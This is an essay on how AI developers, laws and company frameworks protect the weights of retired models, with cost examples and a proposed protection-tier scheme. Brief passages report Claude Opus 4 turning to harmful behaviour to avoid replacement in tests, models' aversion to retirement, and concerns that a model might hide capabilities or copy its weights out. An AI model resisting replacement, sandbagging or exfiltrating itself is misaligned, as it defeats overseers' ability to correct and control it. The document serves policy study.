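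### How protection could lapse

While a model is on sale, a product team depends on its servers and has reason to look after them. After retirement the team moves on to the successor, and perhaps nobody is responsible for the old weights. If the security budget follows revenue, the weights also become a lower priority for upgrades. Their protection can weaken without a manager approving a downgrade if staff skip an access review or leave an old storage server out of a round of improvements.

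Copies outside the main store are the easiest to forget. In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, so even under that strict policy two companies held copies. Amazon or Google may still hold a working copy of a Claude model after Anthropic has cleared its own servers. Researchers may have made more copies for experiments. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising RAND's 2024 study, lists unmonitored extra copies among the ways a thief could bypass a company's main defences.

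An inventory organised by product name can also miss fine-tuned versions, although a full fine-tuned copy may be just as useful to a thief as the original. Some are more dangerous, such as those testers produce by malicious fine-tuning, so a company that tests an old model this way has to guard or delete the result as well. Safety reporting may also omit retired models. Anthropic says the Risk Reports it introduced in February 2026 quantify risk across "all our deployed models", which on its face excludes a retired model in storage.

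The worry that AI companies will protect a model less once it stops earning money is based on their incentives, and there appears to be no public evidence that any company has done so. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies don't publish the security level of each old model, and they would be least likely to notice the theft of a copy that nobody monitors. Attackers have used neglected systems to get into large technology companies. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Russian state hackers broke into its corporate email after guessing the password of an old test account, though there are no reports that the breach involved model weights.

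### What retirement makes easier

Once a company retires a model, it no longer has to keep the weights on the many networked machines needed to serve customers. RAND points out that a company can centralise weights on secured servers much more easily than know-how that is spread across code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting stored weights, including with hardware-based encryption, and isolating the store from outside access.

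A developer can secure a retired model's weights more tightly than a flagship's. It can make two or three encrypted copies, store them in separate buildings with no network connection, and wipe every server that used to run the model. It can also split the decryption key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. A corrupt employee then can't decrypt the weights alone, but the company still can if two keyholders leave.

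Storing weights offline replaces much of the risk of theft over a network with a risk of physical theft. Limits on how fast data can leave a server don't stop someone from carrying out a drive, and a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a coat pocket. Encryption removes most of this risk, as long as the thief can't also get enough shares of the key to reconstruct it.

Strong protection may therefore become cheaper just as the commercial reason for it fades. In the earlier invented example, a theft two years after launch would cost the developer $50 million. The cheaper form of online protection costs $10 million a year and leaves a 10% chance of theft, for a total expected cost of $15 million. Suppose that offline storage costs $2 million a year, mostly for guards and secure buildings, and leaves a 1% chance of theft, for a total expected cost of $2.5 million. The developer would choose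 the safer option for purely commercial reasons, and would keep paying for it until a theft would cost less than about $2 million. If the loss starts at $50 million and halves every 7.6 months, it takes nearly three years to fall that far. The online protection would stop paying for itself in less than a year and a half.

These savings depend on the model being fully out of use, which can take a long time. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. By the time OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it. But OpenAI made no immediate change to the API, where one version remains on sale until January 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). The weights will have spent another 11 months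 on live servers by then. A company that wants to be able to revive a model within a day has a reason to keep its weights there even longer.

Research creates a similar problem, because scientists want to compare old models with new ones and every experiment brings the weights out of storage. One compromise is to run the model only on a separate, dedicated network. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 gives storage on a "single-purpose, isolated network" as an example of an interim security measure. Researchers could work there and take away only their results. But the company would have to staff and maintain the network, so frequent research would use up much of the saving.

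Guarding a retired model's original weights can be pointless if derivatives are still in use. A fine-tuned version in service keeps most of the old model's capability online, as does a successor that the developer made by continuing to train the old weights.

### Anthropic's pledge and Claude Opus 3

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The pledge also covers models that it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic gave four reasons for wanting to soften the effects of retirement:

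- Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but turned to harmful behaviour when it had no other option.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

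Anthropic described the pledge as a "small and low-cost first step" that keeps open the option of bringing models back. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. It did not say how it would secure the stored weights, and their security matters more for misuse than how long Anthropic keeps them.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Paying subscribers can still use it, and Anthropic intends to approve requests for API access liberally. After the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic gave it a newsletter, and staff review and post the essays by hand. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

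Because customers can still use Opus 3, Anthropic can't keep all its copies offline. This probably adds little risk, since open models long ago surpassed typical early-2024 flagships in general capability. Keeping a recently superseded model available would compromise security more.

Other developers have published much less. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reports that when GPT-4 left ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that the company would keep its weights on "a special hard drive" to give to historians. His post covers only that model, and giving historians the drive would create another copy to protect. In a forum post titled *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked OpenAI whether it preserves or deletes the weights of a model like GPT-4o after retirement. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a general policy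 on this. Meta and xAI have openly released some of their older models, so other people will still have copies of those even if the companies delete their own.

### Häggström's objection

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have made its pledge. He thinks tests before release are unreliable, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do, and notes that people have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after launch. If Anthropic discovered after release that a model was extremely dangerous in biological weapons, cybersecurity or self-improvement, it would need to shut the model down fast. Keeping the weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", he argues, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out.

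Häggström finds the research case for keeping old models fairly uncontroversial. He also understands the commercial case, although he considers users' attachment to GPT-4o misguided. He thinks the possible welfare of models deserves some precaution. But he rejects preserving weights so that models won't resist being shut down. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI system, they should never have built and deployed it.

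In its safety policy at the time, the May 2025 version, Anthropic said "we will delete model weights" if it could not secure a model to the required standard, even with interim measures. It expected this to be rarely necessary. The November pledge contained no such exception, and Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the safety policy the following February. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic restates the pledge with an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete. Häggström's scenario might well qualify, but Anthropic doesn't define the term.

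A reader replying to Häggström suggested moving the dangerous model to a maximum-security offline facility, letting researchers study it there for a while, and setting a date to delete it permanently. The research could also help defend against a stolen copy. If someone had stolen the model before the developer discovered the danger, the developer would need its own copy to find out what the thief could do with the model.

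*Model weight preservation* calls Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". The essay considers the reply that an unbreakable promise would help people make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. It concludes that such a promise would not be credible, and that one with exceptions for safety would be easier to believe.

The same essay gives reasons to doubt that preservation would do much for a model's welfare. If scientists stored a dead woman's DNA and later used it to create new people, she would not survive as any of them. Similarly, if AI systems have experiences, the subject of those experiences may be a particular running copy or a single conversation, and storing the weights preserves neither. Unlike a person's DNA, a model's weights encode its psychology, but the essay argues that this difference does not affect whether the subject survives.

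In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to retirement itself, so storing a model without running it would not meet the objection. Starlight reports that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement, and suspects that newer ones seem to mind less because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. This evidence is hard to interpret, as Anthropic warns that a model's answers in retirement interviews can depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company.

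The safety gained by deleting a retired model's weights depends on what else a thief could steal. Suppose a flagship and its predecessor could both help with the same attack. The flagship has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the predecessor, in offline storage, has a 0.2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 1.2%, and deleting the predecessor lowers it only to 1%. If the predecessor is instead on a forgotten server with a 10% chance of theft, the combined chance is about 11%, and deleting it lowers that to 1%.

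Häggström's argument is therefore strongest for a model that is dangerous in a way no other model is, or one whose copies the developer can't guard. For most retired models, well-managed offline storage gives nearly the same protection as deletion and lets the developer change its mind.

### What secure deletion requires

An ordinary delete command often removes only the computer's record of where a file is, leaving the data on the drive until something overwrites it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, tells organisations to plan for "irretrievable deletion" of models and cryptographic keys. It also recommends backups that nobody can alter, which protect against sabotage but which a developer may be unable to erase until a set period ends.

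The quickest way to delete weights is to encrypt them from the start and later destroy every copy of the key. This can make the archive unreadable within minutes, which would allow the fast shutdown Häggström wants. But it works only on copies encrypted with that key. The developer still has to find checkpoints, backups, compressed and fine-tuned versions, and any copies held by cloud partners or by customers who run the model on their own premises. It then has to overwrite or physically destroy the drives, and solid-state drives can keep old data in areas that normal overwriting doesn't reach. A company facing a lawsuit, such as a copyright claim, may also have to keep the weights as evidence.

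Outsiders can only partly verify that weights have been deleted. An inspector can watch a machine shred a drive but cannot rule out copies on other drives. Computer scientists have devised tests to confirm that a device's memory has been erased, which work by filling the memory with random data and then querying the device about that data. These tests also cover only the device being inspected.

Regulators have had to rely on a company's word that it has deleted a model. When the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete its facial recognition models in 2021, the company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. If a model is dangerous, a mistaken confirmation could have serious consequences. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a developer no longer has to secure a model's weights once it has securely deleted them, so staff might stop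 looking for a copy they had missed.

### If the company is sold or fails

Anthropic says in its constitution that it will try to find a way to preserve its models' weights even if the company ceases to exist, but it does not name anyone who would take them. If another company bought Anthropic, it would normally get the old weights too. The pledge is a public statement, and probably nobody could make a new owner honour it. An owner who did honour it would not have to keep the weights at any particular level of security.

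Bankruptcy would be riskier, because security staff might leave while the weights were still on the servers. In an American liquidation, a trustee sells the company's assets to repay its creditors. Weights with commercial value would probably go to a high bidder, although the government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds. If a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal data in breach of its privacy policy, the court must appoint an ombudsman to advise on the sale. Bankruptcy law has no similar safeguard for dangerous AI models.

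Nobody might want to buy a bankrupt company's superseded weights. A bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that is worth less than it costs to keep. But in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), which concerned contaminated waste oil, the US Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from an identified hazard. This limit would help with old weights only if such a law required the company to secure them. Otherwise the trustee could stop paying for secure storage. If the only copies were in a commercial cloud, the provider would probably delete them once the bills went unpaid, which would be safer for the public but would break any promise to preserve them.

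While it is still solvent, a developer could choose a custodian, such as a national laboratory, and set up a separate fund that its creditors can't claim. If offline storage costs $2 million a year and the fund earns 4% after inflation, $50 million would pay for it indefinitely. The developer could also instruct the holders of the weights' encryption key to destroy it if no custodian took over. Creditors might challenge that instruction in court if the weights still had a market value, but they would have little reason to if nobody would buy the model.

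## How existing laws and company policies treat ageing models

Under the main laws and company policies, a model's protection depends on what it can do, how it ranks against the newest models, how it ranks against models anyone can download, or whether its weights are public. None of these rules lets security lapse simply because a successor has shipped or the model has stopped earning money. A model's capability does not fade, so a rule based on that alone will cover a dangerous model for as long as the weights exist. The two rankings fall as the field advances, so a rule based on either can stop covering a model that is still dangerous.

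### The EU's security duty and its exemption

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to meet that requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined to sign the Code. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules on these models.

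Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to protect weights against insiders and against outside groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This standard is close to RAND's SL3. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so retiring a model does not end it. Some of the required measures suit old models well, such as keeping a register of every device and location where weights are stored, which makes forgotten copies less likely.

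Commitment 6 exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But one strong open release can exempt many stored models at once, whoever owns them. Kimi K2.6, for example, overtook GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on Epoch AI's general index. It also scored above GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, which earlier open models had already overtaken.

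Whether those models are actually exempt depends on what "inferior" means. It could mean that the closed model is weaker overall, or that it is weaker in every capability that matters. The sentence does not mention particular kinds of harm. These invented scores show why the choice matters:

| Invented scores | Biology | Hacking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old closed model | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Open model A | 50 | 80 | 75 |
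| Open model B | 80 | 50 | 70 |

Suppose only model A is public. If "inferior" means weaker overall, the old model is exempt, even though it is still the best available tool for someone trying to make a biological weapon. If "inferior" means weaker in every capability, the developer must keep protecting the old model, which is the better result.

Suppose model B is also public. Attackers could then download a better model for either purpose, so stealing the old one would gain them little. But under the Code's glossary, a comparison between models refers to a single version of each, and neither A nor B beats the old model at everything. The stricter reading would therefore keep the full security duty in place for a model that no longer needs it. Comparing the old model with the best open model in each domain would give the right answer in both cases, but the exemption does not require this.

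The Code supports both readings. Its opening recitals direct signatories to interpret all of it in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours the stricter reading. The Code lists biological and cyber attacks among those risks. However, an appendix on "similarly safe or safer" models requires a separate comparison for each risk, using benchmark scores for general ability and for the specific risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty. A developer could therefore argue that the drafters deliberately left such a comparison out of Commitment 6.

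The stricter reading seems better, because the looser one would let a developer stop guarding a model with a hacking ability that no open model has. Such gaps exist. Kimi K3 failed to take control of the Chrome browser in tests where leading closed models often succeeded. But Commitment 6 specifies no tests for the comparison or procedure for claiming the exemption. The developer makes the first judgement itself and saves money by choosing the looser reading.

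The exemption also removes the whole commitment at once, so a developer could go from guarding against a €1 million operation to having no security duty under the Code. The AI Act still requires adequate cybersecurity, with no such exemption, and the Code still requires signatories to assess systemic risks, including theft, throughout a model's life. But if a developer found the theft risk unacceptable, the remedy would be in Commitment 6, which would no longer apply. The Code does not explain how to resolve this.

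### Rules that follow the newest models

The AI Act's systemic-risk category also covers only models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that met this definition in 2025 could no longer meet it two years later, even though it had not become any safer.

For now, the Act keeps many old models in the category through a cruder test, presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs there. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in an accompanying statement that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, though they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold and to enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier.

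Raising the threshold would spare developers pointless paperwork for many harmless models. It would also end the Code's security duty for dangerous old models as soon as they fell below the threshold, even if nothing equally dangerous was public. A developer with a model just below the new threshold would not have to compare it with an open one.

The reporting rules focus on new models. Before launch, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an updated report at least every six months, but only while the model is among the developer's most capable models on the market. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last one, or if a more capable model will launch within a month. A model that nobody is modifying will usually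 qualify for the first exemption.

A developer must still update the report on an older model if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined its original case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include access to new tools, more computing power when the model runs, and better evaluation methods, which are the main ways an old model can turn out to be more dangerous than its developer thought at launch. But somebody has to notice these changes, and the Code defines post-market monitoring as ending when the developer withdraws the model from the market. The security duty can therefore last longer than the monitoring that would show how much security the model needs.

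Signatories must keep their documentation of a model for at least ten years after launch, even if they have deleted the weights or become exempt from other requirements because a better open model exists.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, follows the same pattern. It explains how the company complies with the EU Code and California's law. OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It also counts storage as a possible source of severe harm, but only the storage of its "most advanced frontier models", which will rarely include a retired model.

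Old models can also reduce the scrutiny of newer ones. Under the Code, a developer can treat an earlier model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. If a later model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would raise the risk, the developer can skip independent outside testing for that risk. Models that reached the market before the Code's publication can serve as references without having gone through its full risk assessment, if there are no other reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. If an old model loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. A developer may therefore need to keep a model's safety assessment up to date even after it stops selling the model.

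### American rules

The US government briefly had a rule that resembled the EU exemption. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The controls did not cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The release of a new most powerful open-weight model would therefore have freed some closed models for export. Like the EU exemption, the rule was based on a model's general power rather than on particular dangers.

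The rule never affected an ageing model. The department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind the rule, and it told its officials not to enforce it. Even if enforced, the rule would have been a limited defence against theft, because it mainly concerned deliberate transfers abroad.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer.

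The law does not define "unreleased". The word more plausibly describes weights that the developer has not published than a model that is not yet on sale. Selling access through an API does not release the weights, so on this reading the requirement covers a retired model in storage as fully as a flagship model. If the word meant "not yet on sale", the requirement would lapse at launch and would not protect superseded models. The EU Code uses "unreleased" to mean unpublished, since its security measures continue after a model goes on sale. OpenAI's framework uses the same word in a single list of protections written for both sets of rules.

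SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An advantage of this fixed threshold is that an old model stays covered as better ones appear, unless the legislature amends the law. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because it excludes smaller models with dangerous capabilities and includes large ones that are harmless.

SB 53 leaves the level of security to the developer, so a company could specify weaker security for old models in its framework and comply with the law by following that framework. The law requires a developer to report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a thief had copied an old model but not yet used it, the theft would not meet that part of the definition.

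The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It treated the theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws use a fixed computing threshold, so a model remains covered as it ages.

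The federal government's 2026 review of frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight models. If so, a developer might be able to publish an old model's weights without that review.

### Developers' own policies

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These policies also matter because SB 53 leaves so much to what each developer writes in its own policy.

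Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave retired models the clearest protection. It set capability thresholds, the safeguards a model needed once it reached them, and the conditions under which the company could "deploy or store" a model. A model past a threshold therefore needed the required security even if no customer could use it. The policy's ASL-3 security standard covered threats from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not from state hackers who specifically targeted the company or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

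The May 2025 policy also measured danger against a fixed baseline. Anthropic assessed whether a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by comparing it with the online resources of 2023. A model that greatly helped an attacker relative to 2023 would still count as dangerous in 2030, even if everyone had access to a better open model by then. A fixed baseline is good for measuring the total risk AI has created, but it can't be used to identify old models that no longer add to that risk.

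Anthropic's policy had no specific procedure for lowering a model's safeguards. It did provide for retesting existing models, including after six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had built up, to find out whether they needed stronger safeguards. But Anthropic had also committed to treating a model as dangerous if the company could not show otherwise, so a better test might in principle have justified lowering the safeguards on a model treated this way.

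The latest version, from July 2026, says less about storage. In it, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. The promise has no time limit and does not mention a model's age. However, it covers the company's protections in general and does not specify whether each old model must keep them. Anthropic could strengthen the security of its current models, move a retired one to a weaker system and arguably still keep the promise.

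Outsiders would have trouble finding out if Anthropic lowered the protection of a retired model in storage. The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and has to describe any noteworthy changes to its safeguards in them, but the reports need not cover retired models in storage.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also uses fixed thresholds. OpenAI decides whether a model reaches the "High" level in biology by comparing the help the model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. A model at that level needs both security controls and safeguards against misuse. The framework treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower limit on what a model can do, and OpenAI says it will reassess its evaluations as techniques improve.

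OpenAI's framework mainly regulates deployments, and a model in storage is not being deployed. However, releasing an existing model's weights can bring the model back under review if its earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. This rule is useful for old flagship models, because their original reports will normally have assumed that the weights would stay private.

OpenAI may soon change these rules. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI was still using the old framework's thresholds.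 The April 2025 text did not yet specify what security a Critical model would need, or what should happen to its weights once OpenAI had replaced it.

For each dangerous capability, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level based on RAND's scale. It appears to have no separate rule for old or retired models. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

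xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 sets a single general standard, under which security should stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. To judge the risk of misuse, xAI measured how often a model answered forbidden questions, and aimed for fewer than one in 20. That is a reasonable test of a product but reveals almost nothing about the hazard of its weights, since whoever holds them can remove the refusals. In the same month, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5.

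### When a rival releases something similar

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response to competitors' actions. These clauses are the closest either company comes to a rule for downgrading safeguards, although neither wrote them with old models in mind.

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases or develops a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. After rigorously confirming this, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in the same area of capability, but only under these conditions:

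- It finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

An open-weight release would be the most obvious trigger, and it would make the last condition very easy to meet, because almost any security is stricter than posting the weights on a public website. The real limit is the requirement not to increase overall risk, which is close to requiring that the public already have something as dangerous.

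Another problem is that the clause lets OpenAI adjust safeguards for a whole area of capability, such as biology, rather than for a particular model. If a rival's open model matched an old OpenAI model but remained far behind the current one, lower safeguards would be reasonable for the old model but reckless for the current one. The condition on overall risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing safeguards for both, but only if the company applies it to each model separately.

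A footnote in Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a similar clause. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer seriously endangered the world by passing, or being about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

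The current policy gives this reasoning a much larger role. Anthropic now lists what it will do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list unless others follow it. If the company believes that AI's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

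These procedures are better than the EU exemption's because a company that relies on a competitor's release must explain itself publicly, and Anthropic's policy also requires people other than the chief executive to agree. But Anthropic's procedure applies to models covered by its Risk Reports, so it would not automatically apply to the downgrade of a retired model, where the argument from marginal risk is often strongest.

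### The case of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standards when it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model could help people with basic training to make weapons of mass destruction. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered insiders with access to the systems that process model weights. The company argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft.

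Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026 and should still have the weights, since it pledged to preserve them. It does not appear to have announced any change in how it protects them.

| Rule | What can end or lower protection | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, security duty | A better downloadable model, publication or secure deletion | Exempt if "inferior" means weaker overall, and uncertain if it means weaker in every dangerous capability |
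| EU Code, six-monthly reports | No longer being among the developer's most capable models on the market | No regular updates since retirement at the latest |
| US export rule | A more powerful open-weight model, or publication | None, as the government abandoned the rule nine days before launch |
| California's SB 53 | Publication | Covered if training used more than 10²⁶ operations, at a level of security that Anthropic chooses |
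| New York's RAISE Act | No change with age | Not yet in effect |
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | New test results, or rivals' failure to use safeguards | ASL-3 security, including in storage |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Nothing specific to old models | A general promise to maintain ASL-3, but no required reporting on stored models |
| OpenAI's framework, if it applied | A rival's High-capability model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards could fall after a public announcement |
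| Google DeepMind's framework, if it applied | Possibly, other developers' failure to adopt similar protections | A recommended security level based on capability |
| xAI's framework, if it applied | No change with age | Security against non-state thieves |

The sharpest contrast is between Anthropic's policy and the EU Code. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter named Opus 4 as an example of the advanced models the obligations were meant for. But in July 2025, the month they published the Code, an open version of Qwen3 passed Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index, though by less than the margin of error. If "inferior" means weaker overall, the EU's security duty may have stopped applying to Opus 4 almost as soon as the Code appeared, two months after Anthropic gave the model its strictest protection yet. After Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, there was little doubt that Opus 4 was weaker overall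 than an open model.

The general comparison does not show whether the weights were still hazardous, because Anthropic was concerned about weapons, which a general index does not measure. Opus 4 may also never have had the dangerous capability. Comparing it directly with the leading open models in biology would give much better evidence, but none of the rules requires Anthropic to do this now that the model is retired.

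The AI Act's timetable leaves another gap, because developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Opus 4 qualifies for this grace period and will have been retired for more than a year when the period ends. By signing the Code, Anthropic promised to apply the Code's security measures in the meantime, subject to the exemption. A developer that had not signed could store a model of the same age without those measures until August 2027 and not breach the Act's security requirement.

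## Setting protection tiers for superseded weights

No existing rule specifies how much security a model like Claude Opus 4 still needs after retirement. To decide, the developer has to combine a judgement about the commercial value of the weights with one about the harm a thief could do with them. No company or government appears to have published a method for doing this with old weights, so the scoring rules and downgrade conditions below are a synthesis of the evidence on ageing models, and no developer has adopted them.

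### Three ways to combine two scores

Suppose a developer gives each model a commercial score, C, and a safety score, S, both from 0 to 5. C measures how much a theft would damage the developer's business, including through lost sales and exposed design secrets. S measures how much harm a theft would make possible beyond what public models already allow, in the domain where that added harm is greatest. The resulting protection tier also runs from 0 to 5, with higher tiers meaning stricter security.

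A new flagship has C = 5 and S = 4. Two years later, its commercial score, C, has fallen to 1, but S is still 4 because no public model can do the same harm.

| Rule | Tier at launch | Tier two years later |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 5 | 1 |
| Average of C and S | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Higher of C and S | 5 | 4 |

Few companies would openly adopt the rule that uses C alone, but a company whose security budget rises and falls with revenue applies it in practice. This rule gives a dangerous old model the same protection as a harmless one with the same sales.

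Averaging C and S lowers the tier by two points even though the model is as dangerous as before. Giving safety more weight makes the drop smaller, but even if S counts for 80% of the average, the tier falls from 4.2 to 3.4. The drop disappears only if C counts for nothing, and then a harmless new flagship with C = 5 and S = 0 would get no protection.

Taking the higher of C and S works better than averaging them because the same security has to serve both purposes. If deterring rivals takes tier 1 and stopping a terrorist group takes tier 4, the average, tier 2.5, would not stop the terrorist group. The higher score is the lowest tier that is adequate for both purposes. Once C has fallen below S, further commercial decline doesn't change the tier.

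The higher score is a good approximation to the total damage if each point on the scale stands for a tenfold increase. It can therefore set the tier even if, as an economist might argue, the tier should depend on the sum of the two kinds of damage. Suppose a score of 1 means $1 million and a score of 4 means $1 billion. Two years after launch, a theft would do $1.001 billion of damage in total. The higher score corresponds to $1 billion, while the average, 2.5, corresponds to only about $32 million. The higher score is least accurate when C and S are equal, and even then it understates the total by half, or 0.3 of a point.

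US federal agencies already use this logic for their computer systems. They rate how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and the highest rating decides the system's category. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, a control from the standards agency NIST, calls this the high-water mark. A system that handles several types of information takes the highest rating of any of them, according to *3.1 selecting security control baselines*. By the same reasoning, an archive of ten old models needs the protection tier of its most dangerous model.

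*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a similar rule for deciding who may use an AI system. It rates each system on capability, autonomy, domain of use, and a combination of purpose and demonstrated safety, then assigns the highest of the four resulting tiers. A harmless purpose cannot lower the tier, so a company could not loosen the controls on an old flagship model by relabelling it as a teaching tool.

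### Where the higher score misleads

The rule relies on scores that will be crude, and errors in them tend to push the tier up. Suppose a model's true scores are both 3, and each estimate is equally likely to be a point too low, correct, or a point too high. If the errors are independent, the tier is too high in five cases out of nine and too low in only one. If the developer rates biology and hacking separately, there are three estimates, and the tier is too high about 70% of the time.

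Rating a model too high is safer than rating it too low, but if staff do it often enough, nearly every model ends up in the same tier. Because tests cannot show that a model is safe, cautious staff might give every recent flagship an S of 4. The tier would then not help a security team decide which of fifteen old models to move to better storage first. *RA-2 Security Categorization* offers agencies the partial remedy of ranking systems again within each level. Concrete definitions would probably help more. For example, S = 4 could mean that a small group with basic scientific training could cause mass casualties with the model but not with any public one.

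Under this rule, a manager who wants to save money can't lower the tier by pointing to poor sales, but can still argue that the safety score, S, should be 2. The conditions for a downgrade therefore have to cover how the developer revises the scores.

### What a downgrade should require

The developer should first retest the model with current elicitation methods. Zhang recommends that evaluators specify which attackers they are considering before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. This is especially useful when the company hopes for a particular result. Without a prior specification, a tester who found that a well-funded team could misuse the model might decide afterwards that only amateurs mattered.

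Next, the developer should compare the model with the best public models in each domain of harm and lower S only as far as the worst domain allows. If open models have overtaken the old model in hacking but not in biology, the tier should stay where it is because of the biology score.

Engineers who know the current flagship should also check which of its design secrets the old weights would reveal. This affects C, but may not change the tier immediately. In the worked example, a shared architecture might raise C from 1 to 3, but S would keep the tier at 4. The check becomes important once S has fallen. If S dropped to 1, the model would belong in tier 3 with the shared architecture and tier 1 without it.

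Somebody outside the product team should make the decision, since the product team gains from cheaper storage and freed hardware. Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign their own tiers. Developers can assign them quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Legal thresholds have more authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent evaluation body such as a national AI safety institute. Outside certification is probably excessive for a move from tier 4 to tier 3 inside a company, and the head of security could decide. Publishing the weights of a model that once scored 4 for safety is a much bigger step, so an independent body should at least check the evidence.

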